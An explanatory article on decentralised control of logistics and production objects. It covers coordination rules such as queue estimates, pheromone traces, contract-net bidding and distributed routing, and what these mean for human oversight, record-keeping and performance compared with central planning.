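# Decentralised control of autonomous logistics and production objects, and what it means for human oversight

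## What does it mean for goods, machines and vehicles to control themselves?

Decentralised control is a way of running factories, warehouses and transport networks in which parcels, load carriers, machines and vehicles, or software that represents them, make decisions that a planning department or central computer used to make. They decide, for example, which machine works on a part next, which truck takes a package and which robot fetches a pallet. Engineers also call this autonomous control, and use the term "logistic objects" for the things that make the decisions. "Decide" here means only that an object's software compares options by some rule and picks one, and that its choice takes effect without approval from a person or a higher computer.

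How much people can still supervise depends on which decisions have moved and where they are now made. This is easiest to see by following a single order.

### One order, told twice

When a conventional factory receives an order for forty pump housings, which need milling, drilling and washing, decisions about it pass down a hierarchy that engineers draw as a pyramid. *Autonomous Systems in Intralogistics* (Fottner, Clauer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of material flow inside sites such as factories, warehouses and ports, numbers the levels from 4 at the top to 0 at the bottom. At Level 4, the company's planning system accepts the order, reserves the castings and assigns the job to a particular week. Level 3 is short-term planning, where a scheduler, human or software, assigns the batch to milling machine 2 at ten on Tuesday and then to a specific drill. Level 2 coordinates the equipment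 and routes the batch to the machine. Level 1 consists of the sensors and the controllers that switch motors on and off, and Level 0 is the physical work of cutting and carrying.

Reports go up through the same levels. Suppose the spindle of milling machine 2 fails at 9:40. The machine's controller detects the fault almost at once, but it has no authority to do anything about the pump housings. The report goes up to Level 3, the scheduler revises the plan, and new instructions come down. Until then, the batch waits at the failed machine. Planners can reduce the disruption by building slack into the schedule, but this wastes capacity on quiet days. They can also reschedule often, but this makes the plan too unstable for anyone downstream to rely on.

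Now give the batch a radio tag and an agent, a program that pursues a goal on its behalf. Level 4 still accepts the order and sets the due date, but nobody assigns a machine. When the castings are ready, the agent requests the number of waiting jobs from each milling machine, and the batch goes to the shortest queue. This is about the simplest rule in the survey by Windt, Becker and colleagues (2010), in *A classification pattern for autonomous control methods in logistics*; others use auctions or imitate ants. After milling, the agent does the same for the drills. If machine 2 breaks down at 9:40, a batch that has not yet chosen takes another machine, and no machine schedule needs revising because there was none. (A batch already standing in machine 2's queue gains nothing unless its rule lets it choose again.)

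The batch now does most of the work of Level 3 and some of Level 2. People wrote the shortest-queue rule and set the due date, but nobody decided that this batch would go to machine 3 on Tuesday. If the customer later asks why it did, the factory will need the queue lengths from that moment to explain, and it may not have recorded them.

### The Bremen definition

In 2007, researchers in Bremen published the definition of autonomous control that this literature keeps returning to. Hülsmann, Scholz-Reiter and Windt quote it from Windt and Hülsmann's book when presenting a later volume of essays on the subject. It describes autonomous control as "processes of decentralized decision-making in heterarchical structures", and assumes a non-deterministic system whose elements interact and have both the "capability and possibility" to make decisions. The aim is greater robustness and "positive emergence",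 meaning good behaviour of the whole system that nobody programmed and that arises from interactions between its parts. The word "positive" expresses a hope about how the system will behave.

In decentralised decision-making, each element makes its own decisions. It needs both capability (sensors, data and a processor) and possibility (real alternatives and permission to choose among them). If a factory has only one milling machine, its pump housings have nothing to decide, however capable their tags are. Fottner and colleagues, following earlier work by Scholz-Reiter and Freitag, make the related point that a subsystem's degree of autonomy depends on how much freedom the level above grants and on the subsystem's ability to use it. This implies that whoever grants the freedom can in principle withdraw it.

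In a heterarchical structure, unlike a hierarchy, units deal with one another as equals and have no permanent superior. The units almost have to interact, since a batch cannot go to the shorter queue unless the machines report their queues to it.

Windt and Hülsmann call a system non-deterministic if nobody can predict its behaviour over a longer period, even when all its states are known. This is looser than the mathematical use of the word. The shortest-queue rule is deterministic in the mathematical sense, because the same queues always send the batch to the same machine. But each choice changes the queues the next batch finds, so an unforeseen rush order on Tuesday morning can put many of Wednesday's batches on different machines. Monostori, Valckenaers and colleagues (2015), in *Cooperative control in production and logistics*, list such "butterfly effects" among the drawbacks of cooperative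 control, and Fottner and colleagues add that prediction gets harder as the number of independent decision-makers grows. The limit applies to the long run, though, and Monostori and colleagues also describe a system of agents that generates short-term forecasts for a 3D-printing operation.

This part of the definition matters most for oversight. A supervisor can use a central schedule both to predict what will happen and to check what has happened. If the schedule puts the pump housings at machine 2 and the supervisor finds them at machine 3, the supervisor knows something is wrong. Without a schedule, their location alone doesn't reveal a problem. The supervisor can still check that the batch followed its rule, or watch totals such as lateness and queue length, but cannot compare events with a plan. Testing beforehand is of limited help because, as Fottner and colleagues warn, simulation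 results are valid only for the exact scenario simulated. Whoever approves such a factory therefore approves its rules and limits without having seen most of the situations they will produce.

### Moving, computing and deciding

Windt and colleagues also give a shorter definition of autonomous control as the ability of logistic objects to process information and to make and execute decisions on their own. This version is easier to remember, but it leaves out heterarchy, which makes it easier to confuse autonomous control with machines merely moving by themselves. bidt's *autonomous systems*, a reference page from a Bavarian research institute, reports that the German engineering academy acatech describes a system as autonomous if it can reach a predetermined goal independently and adapt to the situation, without human control or detailed programming. A mobile robot that finds its own way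 round a parked forklift plausibly meets this description, though it may not choose what it carries. Fottner and colleagues describe vehicles like this, which navigate freely around obstacles but receive their transport orders from central IT systems. Central software that assigns orders and routes to mobile robots is usually called a fleet manager, and in such a warehouse it has most of the control over the flow of goods.

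Distributed control, which spreads computation over many devices, is a separate concept. Monostori and colleagues describe a distributed control system as having several decision-making units that work in parallel and are "not necessarily autonomous"; a central controller often regulates them. Engineers split a large control task this way because the smaller parts are simpler to design and quicker to compute. One conveyor in Fottner and colleagues' survey consists of hexagonal modules, each with its own control board and a link to its six neighbours. A central controller still monitors the whole system and sends the commands, and the boards carry out the movements.

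Control is decentralised only where the objects decide among themselves what happens next. The same survey describes a sorting system by Seibold and Furmans, also a surface made of small conveyor modules, in which the modules plan and reserve each item's route by exchanging messages. The two machines might look much alike, but a rough way to tell them apart is to check whether anything still chooses the next step when the central computer stops.

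The test can mislead in one case, when a hundred agents, each bargaining for its own order, all run on a single server. Authority is then distributed but computation is centralised, so a person can halt the whole system by shutting down that server. This would not be possible if the agents ran on a hundred separate devices on the floor.

### From central plan to heterarchy

Hierarchical control is at one end of the range: a central planner fixes machines, times and routes in advance, and lower levels carry out the plan. Heterarchical control is at the other end, where the objects settle everything among themselves. In *ADACOR*, their design for a factory control system, Leitão and Restivo (2006) judge that hierarchical control optimises production well but responds weakly to change. Heterarchical control responds well, but it cannot guarantee a good overall result because each decision rests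 on partial knowledge. Experiments are needed to show when each performs better. *A proposed structure for distributed shopfloor control* notes that heterarchical control also gives up the clean central tracking of data that a hierarchy provides. This makes incidents harder to investigate.

Hybrid control lies between fully central and fully decentralised control. A central plan or supervisor sets limits, and the objects decide within them. Leitão and Restivo wanted a system "as decentralised as possible and as centralised as necessary". Their system has a software unit for each product, order and resource, plus supervisor units that coordinate groups. They classed human operators as resources, along with robots and machine tools.

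Each resource unit has an "autonomy factor", a variable that sets how closely it follows the supervisor's proposals. When there are no disturbances, the factor is low and the unit accepts the optimised schedule it receives. A breakdown triggers a recalculation based on the old value, the estimated time to recover, and a signal of how serious the disturbance is. This signal spreads to neighbouring groups and fades as it passes through further levels of supervisors. Once the resource units have more autonomy, the order units can allocate work with them directly by auction, without the supervisor. *Switching mode control strategy in manufacturing execution systems* describes a related design that switches scheduling and routing between centralised and decentralised operation, in both directions, when disturbances occur.

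These designs are sensible engineering, but they are awkward to supervise because decision-making moves to a different place when something goes wrong, which is when an operator most needs to know where it is.

Other hybrids keep a fixed division of labour between central and local control. In a scheme by Demesure and colleagues, summarised by Fottner and colleagues, a central program checks the planned paths of free-ranging vehicles for conflicts, and the vehicles resolve any it finds by negotiating right of way according to priority. How decentralised a warehouse is therefore usually depends on the decision in question, such as assigning a task, choosing a route or settling which vehicle yields at a crossing.

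### Where the idea came from

Engineers were proposing heterarchical shop floors by the mid-1980s, and the 1990s produced many named concepts. Monostori and colleagues list fractal, random, biological and holonic manufacturing among them. Holonic manufacturing takes its central idea, the holon, from the writer Arthur Koestler. A holon is a part with its own identity that contains smaller parts and belongs to a larger whole, as a machine contains tools and belongs to a production cell. In 1998 Van Brussel and colleagues published PROSA, a reference architecture named after its product, resource, order and staff agents. Leitão and Restivo's product, order and resource units closely resemble the first three.

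The University of Bremen applied the idea to logistics as a whole in Collaborative Research Centre 637, "Autonomous Cooperating Logistic Processes: A Paradigm Shift and its Limitations", which the DFG, Germany's main public funder of research, supported from 2004 to 2012. According to the funder's record, DFG's *SFB 637*, the centre aimed to develop a theory of autonomy in logistics, create methods and tools for control, and study the effects on logistics systems. Its projects included work on routing in transport networks, radio tags inside cast metal parts, and the storage of cars at a vehicle terminal. None of the roughly two dozen project titles mentions human operators or liability.

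When the centre opened, radio tags and factory Wi-Fi were still spreading. From 2011, such technology came under the label Industry 4.0, which started in Germany and soon spread internationally. Decentralised decision-making became one of its principles, with products that route themselves through a factory as an example. Connectivity was another principle, though a machine can be connected without making any decisions.

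Advocates' reasons for autonomous control changed little over these years, and the first was complexity. With three machines at each of three stages, a single order has 27 possible routes. Ten orders have 27 to the tenth power, or about 200 trillion, combinations of routes, before counting the sequence in which each machine takes its jobs. Planning programs don't check these combinations one by one, but their number helps explain why people looked for a way to avoid the whole calculation. *Dynamics of Autonomous Control in Production Logistics* presents it as "often stated" that central architectures rapidly become more complex, less fault-tolerant and less flexible as they grow, and that conventional planning copes poorly with disturbances. The field started from these claims as assumptions, and they still needed to be tested.

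The remaining reason for decentralising control is the difficulty of getting information to a central planner. The DFG record argues that the dynamics and structure of logistics networks make it very hard to supply such a planner with all the information it needs, and *A proposed structure for distributed shopfloor control* likewise finds hierarchies limited by the breadth, quantity and timeliness of information. In the story of the broken spindle, the information is available at the machine, but the authority to act on it is two levels up. This argument looks weaker than it did in 2004, because the tags and networks that let a batch read one queue also let a central computer read all of them a moment later. It is still difficult to compute a good answer in time, and where several companies are involved, they are still reluctant to give internal data to a common centre.

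### What human oversight consists of

All of those reasons concern how well goods flow, which is a separate matter from human oversight. Human oversight is people's ability to understand what a system is doing, intervene in time, and be answerable for it.

The ability to intervene, the ability to understand what the system is doing, and responsibility for the outcome can easily fall to different people. A night-shift operator with a stop button can intervene without knowing why forty housings are circling the hall. An engineer who reads the logs a week later may understand everything, but too late to intervene. A plant manager may have to answer to the customer for a delay that she could not have seen or prevented.

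Decentralised control makes a system harder for people to understand and to intervene in. It is harder to understand because information is held locally and the whole is, as Monostori and colleagues concede, more complex to analyse than a centralised system. *Specifying Self-organising Logistics System* defines its subject as a logistics system that can function without significant human intervention and without central control by software. Such a system removes people's routine part in the work and also the central software through which they would ordinarily intervene, for example by sending a stop command.

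Engineering vocabulary can mislead readers about who is answerable. Fottner and colleagues rank automation in stages modelled on the levels of self-driving cars. At the lowest stage, responsibility belongs to the driver of a manual forklift, and at the highest, "the overall responsibility is fully assumed by the system". Responsibility here means handling the situation from minute to minute. People remain answerable even after every decision has moved to the objects, because nobody can sue or dismiss a conveyor, but it can then be hard to say which people.

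## How do the objects coordinate without a central plan?

Logistic objects coordinate by following rules that engineers wrote in advance, most of which belong to one of four families. An object can estimate how long it would wait at each machine, read the records that earlier objects left there, collect offers, or send a query through a whole transport network to find a route. The families differ in the information an object has when it chooses, the messages it sends and the quantity it optimises. These differences determine what an investigator can find out later.

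Most of this section uses the forty pump housings as an example. They need milling, and any of three machines can do it.

| | Work already in the queue | Time to mill the housings | Estimated total | Average time recorded for earlier parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | 5 hours | 2 hours | 7 hours | 5.5 hours |
| Machine 2 | 3 hours | 3 hours | 6 hours | 6.5 hours |
| Machine 3 | 4 hours | 2.5 hours | 6.5 hours | 6 hours |

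### Estimating the wait

The shortest-queue rule compares the number of waiting jobs, which is a poor guide when jobs differ in length, since two large castings can occupy a machine for longer than five small ones. The queue length estimator, which the Bremen researchers used in many of their simulations, compares hours instead. For each machine, it adds the planned processing times of the queued orders to the time the machine would need for the new order. The new order goes to the machine with the smallest total. For the housings, the totals are 7, 6 and 6.5 hours, so they go to machine 2, even though it is the slowest of the three at this job.

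The order needs little information. It sends one short query to each machine, and the machines report their queues. It then minimises its own finishing time at the next stage, ignoring those of other orders. The housings add three hours to the next order's wait by going to machine 2, but would have added only two at machine 1. The rule also ignores the state of the drills that the housings will need afterwards. This short horizon is normal. In eight of the fourteen methods in the survey by Windt and colleagues, the part itself chooses one step at a time, using data held at least partly at the machines.

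The six hours are only an estimate. In the original version, each machine processes orders in the sequence they arrive, so no later order can overtake the housings. A variant, the due date method, chooses machines by the same rule but sorts each queue by urgency. If a rush order with four hours of milling arrives at machine 2 while the housings are waiting, their six hours become ten. Estimates can also be wrong when two orders choose at the same moment. Two identical batches that query the machines together will both find three hours of work at machine 2 and go there. The later one will need nine hours, although machine 3 would have finished it in six and a half. An engineer can prevent this by making each machine add a new order to its queue before it answers the next query.

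Windt and colleagues class the queue length estimator as using future data, because it adds up work still to be done. They warn, however, that planned times are often averages of past ones and should then count as past data. The estimate's accuracy then depends on how closely today's castings resemble last month's.

### Reading the records of earlier parts

The pheromone method uses no planned times. Ants mark their paths with scent, which evaporates unless they renew it. A short path to food gathers more scent because ants renew it more often, and other ants follow the strongest trail. *Autonomous control of production networks using a pheromone approach* (Armbruster, de Beer and colleagues, 2006) applies this to factories. When a part leaves a machine, its throughput time, meaning waiting plus processing, becomes available to the parts behind it. A new part compares each machine's average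 throughput time for similar parts and goes to the machine with the lowest.

The parts send no messages to one another and communicate only through the records, much as the simulated ants in *Ant Colony Control for Autonomous Decentralized Shop Floor Routing* do by altering a shared environment and reacting to it. The average covers only the last few parts, so older records drop out, just as old pheromone evaporates.

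In the example, earlier parts took an average of 5.5 hours at machine 1, 6.5 at machine 2 and 6 at machine 3, so the housings go to machine 1. But those parts went through before the present queue at machine 1 built up. Judging by that queue, the housings will need seven hours there, one more than at machine 2.

The correction is slow. Suppose the average for machine 1 covers the last four parts, which took 5, 5, 6 and 6 hours. If the next part takes seven hours, its record replaces the oldest and the average rises only to 6. Another seven-hour part brings it to 6.5. In the meantime, new arrivals read a figure that is too low and join the queue. An engineer can speed up the correction by averaging only the last two parts, but then one part delayed by chance can drive others away from a good machine.

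In return, the method's records include everything that delayed a part, such as a worn tool or a missing operator, whether or not anyone planned for it. They do not include the sequence of waiting jobs, which affects how long tool changes take, so the Bremen researchers had to add a correction term. A machine with a bad record may also receive no parts, and so produce no new records to show that it has recovered. The ant colony design, as Windt and colleagues summarise it, avoids this by letting old traces expire with time and, optionally, by sending some parts to a machine at random. Both measures are sensible, but the second means that a part can be at machine 3 only because of a random number.

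The Bremen group also combined the two methods by taking a weighted average of their figures. With the numbers above, the choice of machine depends on the weights. If the weights are equal, all three machines come out at 6.25 hours. With slightly more weight on the queues, the housings go to machine 2, and with slightly more on the records, they go to machine 1.

### Collecting offers

A machine's controller often has information that an order lacks, such as a tool change due at noon. Negotiation lets the machine use that information. The order announces what it needs, the machines reply with offers, and the order picks one. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) sets out the best-known procedure of this kind. Smith designed it for networks of computers that share the work on a large problem, and illustrated it with sensors and processors that map vehicle traffic.

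A node (a computer in the network) that has a task to give away sends an announcement containing a short description of the task, the conditions a bidder must meet, the information a bid should contain, and a deadline for bids. Other nodes check whether they meet the conditions and rank the task against others on offer. When a node becomes idle, it can bid on one of these tasks. The announcing node ranks bids as they arrive. It awards the contract as soon as a bid is satisfactory, or waits for the deadline. The winner does the work and sends back a report.

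Both sides therefore choose. In Smith's example, the processors look for sensors spread well across their area, while the sensors look for the nearest processor. If the housings use this procedure and each machine calculates its bid with the queue length estimator, the bids are again 7, 6 and 6.5 hours, and machine 2 wins. But if machine 2 has a one-hour tool change ahead, it can add that hour and bid 7, so the housings go to machine 3.

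No node is permanently in charge. A node that has won a contract can divide the work and announce the parts as subcontracts, which it then awards. The awarding node can also cancel a contract with a termination message, and the contractor must then stop the work and every subcontract beneath it. This is useful because one message can halt a whole branch of activity. But Smith gives this power to the awarding node, so a person who wants to use it has to find that node first.

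An announcement may get no bids because every suitable node is busy, because they have all ranked other tasks higher, or because no node is capable of the work. Repeating the announcement helps in the first two cases but not in the last. Smith therefore lets the announcing node require an immediate reply that states whether a node is busy, is ineligible or has ranked the task too low. He also lets a node award a contract directly, without bidding. The recipient can refuse it but must then give a reason.

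Factories need a further step because the negotiation is over physical objects that have to be moved. *Modelling and Simulation of Autonomous Logistic Processes*, by Scholz-Reiter, Hildebrandt and Kolditz, describes a sequence in which a workpiece requests an operation and each machine replies with a possible completion date. The workpiece selects a machine and notifies it on arrival. The machine checks only at this point whether it can process that particular piece, and then accepts or refuses it. A refusal in a computer network takes only a few messages, but in a factory it can leave forty castings in front of the wrong machine, and a person or a vehicle has to take them away.

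#### The car that chooses its parking space

The Bremen researchers designed a short negotiation for vehicle compounds, the large car parks, many of them at seaports, where new cars wait on their way to the dealer. Up to 100,000 cars can stand on a large compound at any one time. Some go straight on to a truck, train or ship, and others first visit a workshop, where staff wash them or install equipment. In the design, software agents represent both the cars and the parking areas:

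1. The agent of a newly unloaded car sends out a request that gives the car's location and its next destination.
2. Each parking area with a free space calculates the travel time from the unloading point to the space and from there to the next destination, and sends the total as its offer.
3. The car's agent compares the offers and takes the shortest total.

Suppose an area by the quay is two minutes from the ship but nine from the workshop, and an area further inland is five minutes from the ship and three from the workshop. The totals are eleven and eight minutes, so the car goes inland. A rule that always filled the area nearest the ship would have put it by the quay.

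The parking areas also have a goal, which is to be as full as possible. This gives them a reason to make an offer whenever they have room, but it does not affect which offer wins, because only the car's agent chooses and it considers only travel time. If the designers had let the parking areas choose instead, the same messages would have filled the compound differently. Whose interests a negotiation serves therefore depends on who makes the selection and by what measure. The researchers simulated this negotiation and compared it with a central assignment by fixed priorities.

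#### Chains, markets and half-measures

Negotiations can also run in chains. Another Bremen system plans deliveries for a company that rents out equipment for concerts and similar events. A "list agent" for each event asks the agents of all items of the right type for offers. A loudspeaker's agent, for example, checks whether the loudspeaker is free on those days, then asks the vehicle agents whether any of them can deliver it and at what cost. Once it has their offers, it makes its own offer to the list agent, which picks the best one it receives. If the company's stock isn't enough for all the events, a human project manager has to approve renting extra vehicles or equipment before the agents try again.

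In the market-based method that Windt and colleagues describe, the parts bid for access to the machines, instead of the machines bidding for the parts. Each part has a list of operations and a budget of virtual money for each operation, and the highest bidder goes first. Windt and colleagues admit that it is unclear how to set the budgets, which is a serious gap because the budgets decide which customers' orders go first. But Windt and colleagues also suggest that price levels could reveal the state of the whole production process. A supervisor who sees the price of drilling double within an hour would know where the bottleneck is without reading the negotiations.

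In some designs, the objects settle only which of them takes each job. In a master's thesis at Delft, *Self-organisation in Intralogistics*, Chandrashekar (2021) simulated robots that carry components from a warehouse to assembly stations. A central platform collects the orders and queues them, with urgent ones at the front. It sends the first order in the queue to the robots, the available ones reply with their distance to the loading point, and the nearest gets the job. Because the platform determines which job comes next, a supervisor can change that by rearranging one queue.

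### Finding a route through a network

Looking one step ahead works for the housings because any of the drills can take them once they leave the mill. A package going from Hamburg to Munich has to compare complete routes, because if it boards a truck to Berlin, it has to continue from there. It also has to find trucks that will drive those routes, while the trucks are looking for routes where they will find packages, so neither can plan well without knowing the other's plan.

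Wenning, Rekersbrink and colleagues proposed the Distributed Logistic Routing Protocol in *Autonomous Control by Means of Distributed Routing* to coordinate packages and trucks without a central plan. They rejected having every new package broadcast its plans to the whole network because this would be wasteful, and unreliable because some trucks would be out of range. Instead, the depots where roads meet store the information. Each depot has only part of it, so there is no central record.

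The procedure comes from ad-hoc radio networks, in which wireless devices pass on one another's messages without a fixed router. When a truck or package needs a route, it sends a request to the depot where it is or the next one it will reach. The depot adds its record of planned arrivals and passes the request to neighbouring depots, which do the same. This continues until the request reaches the destination or a limit on the number of steps. The last depot then sends the collected information directly back to the truck or package. Requests travel along several paths, so the truck or package receives several replies. It waits until a time limit or a maximum number of replies is reached, then chooses a route. It withdraws its old route, if it had one, and registers the new one with the depots along the way, so that they can include it when they handle later requests.

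The protocol does not specify how each object evaluates the replies. In *A distributed routing concept for vehicle routing problems* (Rekersbrink, Makuschewitz and Scholz-Reiter, 2008), packages look for short routes and trucks look for routes that keep them well loaded. In an early version by Wenning and colleagues, each depot calculates a score from the routes registered there. Packages on their way raise the score and truck capacity lowers it, but a truck's capacity counts half as much with each further unit of distance from the depot. To bring the two together, packages look for low scores, where they are likely to find space, and trucks look for high scores, where they are likely to find cargo.

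This didn't work without additional rules, which Wenning and colleagues call crucial and found only by running simulations. Trucks needed a bonus for continuing a route they had already started. Packages that recalculated had to avoid routes leading back to where they had just been. And if a package had registered several alternative routes through the same depot, the depot could count only one of them.

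The information at the depots is also uncertain by design, because each depot's register lists plans, many of which won't be carried out. A package isn't guaranteed a place on any particular truck, so it registers several alternatives and cancels the rest once a truck has picked it up. Trucks check their options at every depot and may change course.

Unlike a lost data packet in a radio network, a lost pallet can't be sent again. But transport by road takes hours or days rather than fractions of a second, so there is plenty of time to exchange messages and calculate before a truck leaves. Even so, the number of messages can become unmanageable. Rekersbrink and colleagues point out that if every place is directly connected to every other, the number of requests grows factorially. With five places there are 16 routes from one to another that visit nowhere twice, with ten there are about 110,000,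 and with eighteen about 57 trillion. Their own test network covered eighteen German cities but had only 35 of the 153 possible direct connections, because motorways don't link every pair. To avoid "enormous communication", *Clustering and routing model for transport logistics using software agents* (2011) groups the objects into clusters. Other ways to limit the messages are to cap the length of the search or to reuse answers from earlier requests.

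Rekersbrink and colleagues eventually want the protocol to control nearly all transport in a country such as Germany, a scale at which they consider it impossible to calculate the best plan centrally. They imagine it running independently of individual haulage companies, which would remain free to make their own decisions. They also list the possibility of manual intervention among its advantages. An operator could presumably intervene by changing a route that a truck had registered, but the trucks and packages that had planned around that route would then recalculate, and the operator would have no easy way to see how far the effects spread.

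### Architectures that hold the rules

Besides a rule for choosing a machine, a control system needs a way to store the instructions for making a pump housing, keep track of the due date and run the machines. The PROSA architecture divides this work among its four kinds of holon. A product holon contains the instructions for making a type of product, such as the sequence of milling, drilling and washing. An order holon represents a particular job, in this case the forty housings, and has to get it finished correctly and on time. A resource holon is a machine and the software that controls it. The order holon gets the sequence of operations from the product holon, then arranges each operation with the resource holons.

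Those three kinds of holon could run a factory on their own, but staff holons can advise them. For example, a scheduling program can be a staff holon that calculates that the housings should go to machine 2 at ten o'clock. The order and resource holons will normally take this advice, but they make the final decision and can ignore it if the machine has broken down. PROSA thus keeps the benefit of central calculation without giving the central program authority. An operating company that adds a scheduler to such a system therefore can't assume that the holons will always follow its schedule.

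PROSA doesn't determine which rule the holons use to reach an agreement. They can negotiate through the contract net protocol, or they can use traces, a method that Peeters, Van Brussel and colleagues took from insect colonies in *Pheromone based emergent shop floor control system for flexible flow shops*. Windt and colleagues describe another holonic method, in which a management agent bargains with the machines over jobs and penalises them for delays. They warn that the penalties need careful setting, because a machine can make a choice that benefits its own account but harms the factory. Two factories could therefore both follow a holonic design but use quite different rules to move their housings, so anyone who wants to supervise one of them needs to know the rule as well as the architecture.

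Coupling strategies also combine a central schedule with autonomous control, but here the schedule binds the orders to some degree. Strategies differ in extent, meaning which parts of the schedule the orders must follow. A factory might fix the machine for each order and leave the sequence at each machine open, or fix both. Strategies also differ in duration, because the coupling can apply all the time or depend on the state of the system. If it depends on the state, orders follow the schedule unless the system expects them to deviate from it, in which case they choose for themselves.

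In this second setting, suppose the schedule has the housings at machine 2 at ten o'clock, and the spindle fails at 9:40. The system releases the housings from the schedule because they can't start on time. The queue length estimator then compares the two remaining machines, which have totals of 7 and 6.5 hours, and the housings go to machine 3. Orders scheduled on other machines carry on as before until the housings delay those at machine 3, which may then deviate from the schedule too. How far this spreads depends on how large an expected delay has to be before the system releases an order. If the threshold is a few minutes, a single breakdown could release half the factory's orders. If it is several hours, rerouting the housings may gain little over waiting for the repair.

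Coupling again gives the supervisor a schedule to compare events with. But housings at machine 3 could now be there because of either an error or a legitimate departure from that schedule, and the supervisor can tell which only if the system records each release and its reason.

### What a person can inspect afterwards

These methods differ in how well they allow someone to explain to a customer why the housings went to machine 2. The queue length estimator keeps no record of its own. If the machines log when every order arrives and leaves, an engineer can work out the queues at any past moment, but will also need the planned processing times that the rule used, which someone may have corrected since. Saving the three totals with each choice would take almost no storage and make this reconstruction unnecessary.

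The pheromone method needs a trace to function, but that trace is a poor record of decisions. It holds the throughput times of only the last few parts and loses the oldest each time another part leaves, so by the time anyone asks, the figures used to route the housings to machine 1 have probably gone. It also records only what happened at the machine a part visited, not the alternatives at that moment. If the system sometimes chooses at random, the engineer needs a log of those occasions too.

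A negotiation produces the best evidence because its messages set out the options. An announcement, three bids and an award show what was on offer, when and on what terms, and in Smith's protocol a refusal of a direct award comes with a reason. Even a person who can't read the program can see that machine 2 offered six hours and machine 3 six and a half. But somebody has to keep the messages. Smith chose not to register contracts centrally, so as to reduce traffic, and the ranked list of bids exists only at the node that made the announcement. In a factory, that node could be an order's agent, which the system may delete once the goods have left. Unless the order demanded an immediate response, the log also won't show whether a machine that didn't bid was busy, broken or occupied with a job it ranked higher.

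The records of route discovery are spread across the network. Each depot stores the routes registered with it, including alternatives that packages never used, but cancelled routes disappear unless the depot archives them. Each truck stores the replies it compared before choosing a route. To explain one detour, an investigator may have to combine records from several depots and the truck, possibly owned by different companies, and then rerun the truck's method of evaluating routes.

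Where the records are kept depends partly on the hardware. Windt and colleagues observe that a decision is the same whether the part or the machine makes it, as long as the inputs and the goal are the same. An engineer can therefore move the calculation from a tag on a pallet to a computer in the building, where it is much easier to keep a log, and the housings will still go to the same machine. Most of the objects' choices could be made easier to reconstruct than they are by default.

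Even a complete log of offers shows only why each object made its own choices. If the cars on a compound end up crowded into one corner where the trucks can no longer reach them, the log will correctly show that each car accepted the shortest travel time on offer. The investigator will have to look for the cause in the rule, which compared travel times but didn't account for how the cars would get out again.

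## When does decentralised control perform better than central planning?

Decentralised control tends to perform better when orders arrive irregularly or machines often break down. Central planning performs as well or better when conditions are stable. Almost all the evidence comes from simulations, many of them by the Bremen researchers who developed the decentralised methods. More recent work on warehouse robots suggests that a central system can also perform better in busy conditions, provided it computes fast enough.

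### The Bremen test factories

The standard Bremen test was a simulated factory with several stages, several parallel machines at each stage and a queue in front of every machine. An order had to pass through all the stages but could use any machine at each one. Most studies used three stages of three machines. The largest used ten stages of ten machines, which gave each order ten billion possible routes.

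In most of these studies, the rate at which orders arrived followed a sine wave. By changing the height and length of the wave, the researchers could make the factory calmer or more turbulent without changing its machines. They could also add breakdowns, more types of product, and tool changes whose length depended on the previous job. To model production networks, they linked several such factories by transport.

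The freight simulations used networks of 18, 40 and 87 places. The smallest was the network of German cities on which the researchers tested their routing protocol, and the largest came from a map of Central Europe. During a run, new packages could appear, roads could close and truck speeds could vary.

Which method performs best depends partly on how the researchers measure performance. On the shop floor they measured punctuality, the time an order spends in the factory, unfinished work and how busy the machines are. These goals conflict, because a long queue at every machine keeps them all busy but makes orders wait. One Bremen method, built around due dates, scored best when punctuality had a high weight. When the researchers gave more weight to keeping unfinished work low, a combination that used the queue length estimator to choose machines scored higher.

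### Steady and disturbed conditions

A central planner has the advantage of considering all the orders at once, and can weigh the hour that the pump housings would lose at machine 1 against the hour that this would save the next order. But the plan relies on assumptions about arrivals and processing times, and it becomes less useful as these turn out to be wrong.

The Bremen group therefore expected central planning to perform better in static conditions and decentralised control in complex and changing ones. Its most demanding shop-floor comparison, in 2010, supported this. The central methods included several heuristics, which build a schedule using simple rules, and a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best schedules found so far. Orders arrived at random, and the researchers varied the average rate. The central methods did best in static conditions, but their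 advantage shrank as conditions became more dynamic, and the decentralised methods did better in the most dynamic cases. *Potentials and Limitations of Autonomously Controlled Production Systems* (Scholz-Reiter, Görges and Rekersbrink, 2011) likewise concludes that classical planning performs best in "well-defined situations with less dynamics".

The advantage of decentralised control could be small. A 2008 study tested a rule modelled on foraging bees, under which an order weighs a machine's expected lead time and cost. The rule performed about as well as the central plan when there were no breakdowns, and slightly better when there were.

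In freight, the researchers' routing protocol outperformed established optimisation methods on large vehicle routing problems in which orders kept changing. On a related problem, in which trucks had to collect and deliver within set time windows, it did about as well as those methods and in some cases better.

Some decentralised methods coped with disturbance much better than others. The queue length estimator beat the pheromone method when arrivals fluctuated strongly. The pheromone method did best when arrivals fluctuated less, as one would expect, because it responds slowly to change. With the queue length estimator, orders went through in close to the shortest possible time whatever the size of the factory, but the pheromone method performed worse in larger factories.

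Reacting more often didn't always help either. In an early freight simulation, each truck planned a complete round trip. Trucks that replanned at every stop performed worse than trucks that planned once and took into account the cargo waiting further along. The trucks that replanned optimised a whole route but drove only the first leg before discarding it. So sticking to a plan has some value even where conditions change.

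### How much autonomy is best?

*Contributions and Limitations of Autonomous Cooperation and Control in Logistics* (Hülsmann, Scholz-Reiter and Windt, 2011) treats autonomous control as a matter of degree. An engineer can increase it by strengthening any one of its characteristics, such as decentralised decision-making or interaction. The Bremen studies reach different conclusions about whether performance keeps improving as autonomy increases.

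Windt and colleagues, in a 2010 simulation study, and Philipp, in 2014, found that performance rose with the level of autonomy but fell at the highest level, possibly because objects with too much freedom behave chaotically and work against the overall goal. *Autonomously controlled production systems* (Scholz-Reiter, Görges and Philipp, 2009) reports no such fall. In its simulations, more autonomy improved performance at every level of complexity, and the benefit grew as complexity increased. Differences in researchers or factory do not easily explain the disagreement, because Philipp contributed to studies with both results and all the simulations used production data from a supplier of power plants.

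Differences in how the studies measured autonomy might explain their different results. Scholz-Reiter, Görges and Philipp (2009) left the factory's layout unchanged and raised autonomy by putting more of its work systems, meaning groups of workstations, under autonomous control. Windt and colleagues, and also Philipp, changed the planning and control logic itself. Suppose a factory has ten work systems. On the 2009 study's scale, it would reach maximum autonomy once all ten used the decentralised method, even if that method gave the objects fairly little freedom. On the other scale, the same factory might be only halfway up, and performance would fall only once the objects had still more freedom. The two results would then be compatible, because the 2009 study would have stopped before performance peaked.

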